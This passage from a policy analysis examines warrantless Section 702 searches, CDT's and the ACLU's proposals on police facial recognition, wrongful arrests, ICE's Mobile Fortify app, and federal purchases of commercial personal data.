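CDT calls this the "backdoor search loophole". Laperruque told the House committee that it enabled "problematic warrantless surveillance" and risked abuse. His objection is to the missing warrant, so it applies equally whether an agent or an AI system runs the search. Patel (2026) addresses AI specifically, arguing in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that the use of large language models for foreign intelligence surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans.

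The current rules cover searches that use "selectors" associated with Americans, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The FBI needs approval from a supervisor or an agency lawyer, and the search must be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence (The American Prospect, May 2026). An analyst using a language model might not need a selector. She could ask for a summary of everyone in the collected messages who discussed a certain protest, and the answer might name Americans she had never searched for. Unless the agency counted her request as a search for Americans, nobody would have to approve or audit it.

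Ordinary software has already caused a similar problem. In 2024, Congress required FBI agents to record their reasons for these searches and obtain approval, and required the Justice Department to audit the searches. According to the Brennan Center, the department's overseers learned that August that the FBI had a "filtering" tool and that nobody counted or tracked its searches for Americans.

The episode became part of the 2026 debate over renewing Section 702. Klein (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody had documented a case of intentional abuse in nearly two decades, and cited an inspector general's finding that the FBI had implemented all the 2024 search reforms. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, replied that the number of improper searches through the untracked tool was unknown. Her point weakens any claim about how well the reforms worked, but it doesn't show that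 agents deliberately abused the tool.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, credits the program with helping to foil terrorist plots and catch spies, and also mentions evidence of atrocities in Ukraine. But the value of watching foreigners doesn't show that agencies need to search for Americans without a warrant. The PCLOB found in 2023 that agencies hadn't shown such searches to be nearly as valuable as the program as a whole.

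Senator Tom Cotton proposed a bill that would increase internal oversight and ban searches conducted "solely" to find out about an American's exercise of constitutional rights. The Brennan Center objected that none of the bill's 20 provisions changed the standard for searching. The word "solely" would also leave the same loophole as the Framework's ban on tracking protesters.

In the defense act of December 2025, Congress also required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which must develop a policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). The committee can improve the rules, but it isn't an outside check on the Pentagon. Nguyen wants Congress to use the next defense and intelligence bills to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law and fund independent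 evaluation of AI systems.

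## Facial recognition and the personal data behind it

Facial recognition requires a large collection of photographs with names attached and software that compares faces. Jain has written about how companies build such collections, but the detailed rules for police who search them come from CDT as an institution.

### Jain's statement to the Senate

In his statement to the Senate AI Insight Forum on November 8, 2023, Jain used Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, as an example of uncontrolled data collection. He wrote that Clearview "took it upon itself" to gather billions of face images online and built a system that could identify almost anyone. He warned that large collections of training data attract hackers and foreign adversaries. He also raised a concern about data brokers and hostile countries that he later repeated in his House testimony, and added that those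 countries could also target Americans with AI-generated content.

Jain wanted Congress to make companies responsible for privacy, since hardly anyone reads the policies that users supposedly agree to. His main proposal was data minimization, which would let a company collect and process only the data it needs to provide its product or service. He also asked for stronger protection of biometric, genetic and location data, and for a national registry of data brokers that people could use to have their information deleted. He added that AI developers should keep biometric data out of their training sets.

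These proposals address companies more than police. Jain mentions government surveillance only when he describes CDT's work, and he proposes no limit on when an officer may search for a face. His proposals would affect police indirectly, by reducing the data that companies can sell them.

Data minimization might not stop Clearview, however. Its service is face search, so it could claim to need every photo it collects. The extra protection for biometric data would have to prevent that, but Jain doesn't specify in his short statement what that protection would require. A privacy law for companies would also not cover the photos that the government takes for visas and at the border.

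### CDT's rules for police searches

Two months later, on January 19, 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) sent the Justice and Homeland Security departments a comment on police use, *Transparency and Policy Recommendations for Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition*. It lists Jake Laperruque as the contact and doesn't mention Jain, so its recommendations are CDT's position and not a statement by Jain.

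CDT uses "facial recognition" to mean only face identification, in which software compares an unknown face with many stored ones to find out who the person is. The rules don't cover face matching, which checks a face against one claimed identity, because CDT considers it less dangerous and less prone to error. At a traffic stop, an officer could use software to check that a driver's face matches the photo on her license, but couldn't search a database to learn her name.

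CDT's first set of rules covers procurement. Before buying a system, an agency would need independent tests showing high accuracy, including on the badly lit or blurred photos that police often have. The tests would also have to show no difference in accuracy between demographic groups "in all relevant circumstances of use". Taken literally, this requirement could exclude many products on sale. In its own comment to the departments, the ACLU (2024) cites an algorithm that found the right person more than 98% of the time in some government tests but, in others, produced false matches for Black men at over three times the rate for white men.

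Agencies also couldn't buy systems built from photos that the vendor obtained illegally, by fraud, or against a website's terms of service. This would rule out Clearview, which copied billions of photos from social media sites over the sites' objections. CDT points out that the Justice Department has prosecuted such copying as hacking. CDT doesn't think breaking a website's terms should be a crime, but it says prosecuting some people for the practice while paying others who do it is hypocritical.

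Under the transparency rules, agencies would report which crimes they investigate with facial recognition and how often. They would separately count searches for people who aren't suspects, searches for people at protests or other constitutionally protected activities, and uses in immigration enforcement. The FBI used to publish its monthly number of searches but stopped several years before CDT wrote.

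The most important rule on deployment requires an officer to have probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds based on facts, to believe that the unidentified person committed a crime. CDT's main concern is the surveillance of protests and religious services. In 2015, Baltimore police used facial recognition to find and arrest protesters who had outstanding warrants for unrelated offenses. FBI policy allows searches even during an "assessment", an early inquiry that requires no factual evidence of a crime.

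Maine was the first state to adopt the probable cause standard, and its police decide whether they have met it. Montana went further in 2023 by requiring a warrant, which leaves the decision to a judge. CDT supports a law requiring a warrant, but told the two departments that the Maine model would work well as an internal policy. Both states make exceptions for identifying victims, missing persons, and people who are incapacitated or dead. CDT accepts these exceptions and would add one for routine checks when police book someone after an arrest.

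CDT expects the rule to hinder investigators little, because a typical search starts with a picture of someone committing a crime. That reasoning works well for a robbery caught on camera, but less well when police want to identify a bystander who may have seen the robber's car. Police have no grounds to suspect her, and none of the exceptions covers witnesses.

CDT would also limit searches to serious crimes, preferably those that meet the federal definition of a serious violent felony, or else those for which investigators may wiretap a phone. Without such a limit, police could use minor offenses as an excuse to arrest almost anyone. CDT's example is Ferguson, Missouri, a city of 21,000 people where the Justice Department found active warrants for 16,000 people in 2015, mostly for matters such as unpaid traffic fines.

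If a search contributed to a criminal case, prosecutors would have to tell the defendant and provide the relevant details. The FBI's system returns between two and 50 candidates, with 20 as the default, however weak the resemblance. A defense lawyer would want to know who the other candidates were and whether police had altered the photo they used for the search. New York detectives once searched with a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson because they thought the suspect looked like him. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant, Francisco Arteaga, information about the search in his case, including the software's error rates and the list of candidates.

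Finally, CDT wants only trained specialists to run searches. They would work separately from the investigators on the case and be subject to audits. The FBI also searches its database on behalf of state and local police. CDT would let them request a search only for a serious crime, with probable cause, and only if they tell defendants about it. Departments that broke these rules would lose access.

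### Scanning crowds

CDT wants a complete ban on untargeted facial recognition, in which software scans everyone in a video feed to log their identities or look for people on a watchlist. It cites trials by UK police in which 81 to 96 percent of alerts were wrong. CDT calls these "false positive rates", but they are shares of the alerts, not of the faces scanned. As with the traveler-screening software, a system can wrongly flag very few of the people it scans and still be wrong in most of its alerts.

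Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people at a train station, and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software catches 90% of those ten, which gives nine correct alerts. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 49,990 people, or about 50. Officers therefore receive about 59 alerts, and roughly 85% of them point to the wrong person.

The UK figures come from press reports in 2019, and the technology has since improved a great deal. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a British government research institute, tested software used by London's Metropolitan Police. It measured about one false alert for every 6,000 faces at the recommended setting with a watchlist of 10,000 people. At that rate, the station cameras would produce about eight false alerts alongside the nine correct ones. The Metropolitan Police reported that ten of about 2,000 alerts were false in the year to September 2025, when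 it scanned more than three million faces.

CDT's argument from accuracy is therefore much weaker than it was in 2019, at least for well-run systems. But CDT also calls crowd scanning "unacceptable dragnet surveillance" and opposes it even if accuracy improves. An accurate system is better at recording who attended a demonstration or entered a mosque. The 2024 Framework was more permissive, since it presumed that real-time biometric tracking was high-impact but didn't ban it.

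### Wrongful arrests and the ACLU's moratorium

The ACLU agrees with CDT about crowd scanning but also wants federal agencies to stop using facial recognition altogether and to prevent state and local governments from spending federal money on it. The ACLU bases much of its case on six publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States as of January 2024, all of Black people.

The software looks for similar faces, so an innocent person it selects may closely resemble the suspect. If police put that person's photo in a lineup with five others, a witness is likely to choose it. The witness then appears to confirm the match, although she was misled by the same resemblance that led the software to select the photo. This happened in all three of the known Detroit cases. In one, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking committed less than a month earlier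 by a woman who was not visibly pregnant.

In another case, police arrested Robert Williams for a shoplifting in central Detroit, though he had been driving home from work miles away at the time. The software had picked out his expired driver's license photo. His current license photo was in the same database but wasn't among the 243 closest matches, which should have made investigators doubt the result. They didn't mention this when they applied for the arrest warrant.

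Federal agencies defend facial recognition as a source of leads. In 2020 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told the House Judiciary Committee that the bureau used it "for lead value" and not as a basis for arrests or convictions. FBI and Homeland Security policies prohibit arrests based solely on a match. On this view, a wrong match is like a mistaken tip from the public, and ordinary police work should expose it.

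The known arrests show that this safeguard fails easily. In New Jersey, a detective filled out a search request form with a warning in capital letters that a match was not probable cause. He then obtained a warrant based on the match alone, and Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail. CDT calls the "sole basis" policy laudable and wants it written into law, but doesn't consider it enough.

CDT's rules would have helped in some of these cases. Limiting searches to violent felonies would probably have prevented the one that led police to Williams. It wouldn't have protected Woodruff, because carjacking is a violent felony. The probable cause rule wouldn't have protected her either, because police had good reason to suspect the woman in the video but wrongly identified her as Woodruff. Specialist reviewers might have caught that error, but disclosure to the defendant would have come too late to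 prevent the arrest.

The ACLU therefore has a strong argument that careful rules will not prevent every wrongful arrest. But six cases do not give an error rate, and a moratorium would also end facial recognition searches for missing people and crime victims. According to CDT, federal agencies have never reported publicly on how they use the technology in investigations that lead to charges. Without that information, it is hard to compare the crimes it helps solve with the harm it does.

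### Mobile Fortify

In 2025 immigration agents began using facial recognition on the street. An agent from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or Customs and Border Protection points a phone at someone, and an app called Mobile Fortify searches government databases for the face. According to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026), the app returns biographical information and shows whether the person has an order of removal. This is what CDT calls face identification, because the agent may not know who the person is.

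The databases used by the DHS face-scanning app contain more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have pulled images of protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). ICE had used the app over 100,000 times, by one estimate in WIRED's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. Agents relied on it during a large operation in Minnesota in early 2026, which led to about 4,000 arrests by the city of Minneapolis's estimate (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, 2026). When it endorsed a bill against the practice, EPIC (2026) noted that people cannot refuse a scan and that ICE keeps the data for 15 years.

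The app has made mistakes, including misidentifying the same woman twice. WIRED reports that the app, as designed, can't reliably identify people in the street, where lighting and camera angles vary. A larger database also contains more lookalikes. If the person in front of the agent isn't in the database, any match the app returns is wrong.

In November 2025, Laperruque criticized ICE's use of these matches in *ICE’s Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All In Danger* (Laperruque, 2025). He cites Representative Bennie Thompson, who said ICE had told him that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien. Laperruque points out that police departments in Miami, Philadelphia and elsewhere forbid officers to treat a match as a definite identification, as does Homeland Security's own policy. He concludes that ICE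 is either breaking that policy or following new rules that the department has kept secret. This criticism is Laperruque's rather than Jain's, and Jain's statement to the Senate came more than a year before the app.

Homeland Security launched Mobile Fortify to "determine or verify" the identities of people whom officers stop or detain. If a citizen has left her papers at home, an accurate scan could let the agent confirm her status and release her. But if the app misidentifies a citizen, she needs the agent to trust her documents rather than the app.

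Mobile Fortify conflicts with several rules CDT has proposed. CDT wanted Homeland Security to apply the probable cause and serious crime requirements to immigration enforcement too, so agents couldn't scan someone merely to check whether he had overstayed a visa. Field agents run the searches themselves, whereas CDT would leave them to specialists. CDT had warned in 2024 that scans during ordinary stops could lead officers to detain citizens and make them prove their status.

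The rules also have gaps. The ban on crowd scanning doesn't cover Mobile Fortify, because the agent selects one face at a time. CDT wrote its disclosure rule for defendants in criminal cases. Deportation is a civil matter, so a person facing it could have no right under that rule to learn that an app had identified him.

ICE plans to give local police a similar app. The "ICE Task Force Module" would let more than 1,200 departments in 32 states search 250 million images, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had access to such an app by mid-June. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told Cox that the app would draw police into immigration decisions they aren't trained to make. Under CDT's rules for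 federal help to local police, a department would need probable cause of a serious crime before requesting a search.

The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which Senators Markey, Merkley and Wyden and Representative Jayapal introduced in early 2026, would ban immigration officers from using facial recognition and other biometric identification. This is stricter than CDT's 2024 position, which would allow a search for an immigrant whom officers had probable cause to suspect of a serious crime. The ACLU has also challenged the scans in a class action, *Hussen v. Noem*, which alleges that agents choose people to stop and scan by perceived race and ethnicity, according to Mother Jones (2026).

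### Government purchases of commercial data

Federal agencies also buy personal data that companies have already collected. In a 2021 CDT report on this practice, to which Jain contributed, Shenkman and colleagues found 30 publicly available contract awards. Bowman and Dwyer (2026) estimated in a presentation to California's privacy agency that the federal government spends at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year on such data. They also noted that FBI Director Kash Patel had told Congress in March that the Justice Department buys commercial data and uses it in law enforcement operations.

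The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it applied the same reasoning to location history covering even a short period, according to Just Security. Agencies argue that they don't need a warrant when they buy data on the open market. Laperruque rejected that argument in an interview with FedScoop, comparing such purchases to the FBI paying a landlord for the key to a tenant's apartment.

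AI makes purchased data more revealing, as the ACLU and CDT argued in their Anthropic brief, and facial recognition could make it even more so. An agent who identified a protester from a photo could look up her phone in purchased location data and see where she had been for months. The agency could learn much of what it would from a citywide network of face-scanning cameras.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has argued that AI contracts need no further restrictions because law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* criticizes this argument for assuming that analyzing purchased data doesn't count as surveillance.

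The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which Jain urged Congress to pass in 2024, would require a warrant for many of these purchases. The House passed it that year, and Senator Rand Paul tried to attach it to the renewal of Section 702, according to the Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*. The bill stalled in the Senate. Jain's proposals to the Senate forum would address the same problem earlier by limiting the data companies collect, and therefore what brokers can sell. Neither approach would restrict searches of the government's own photos, which Mobile Fortify uses.
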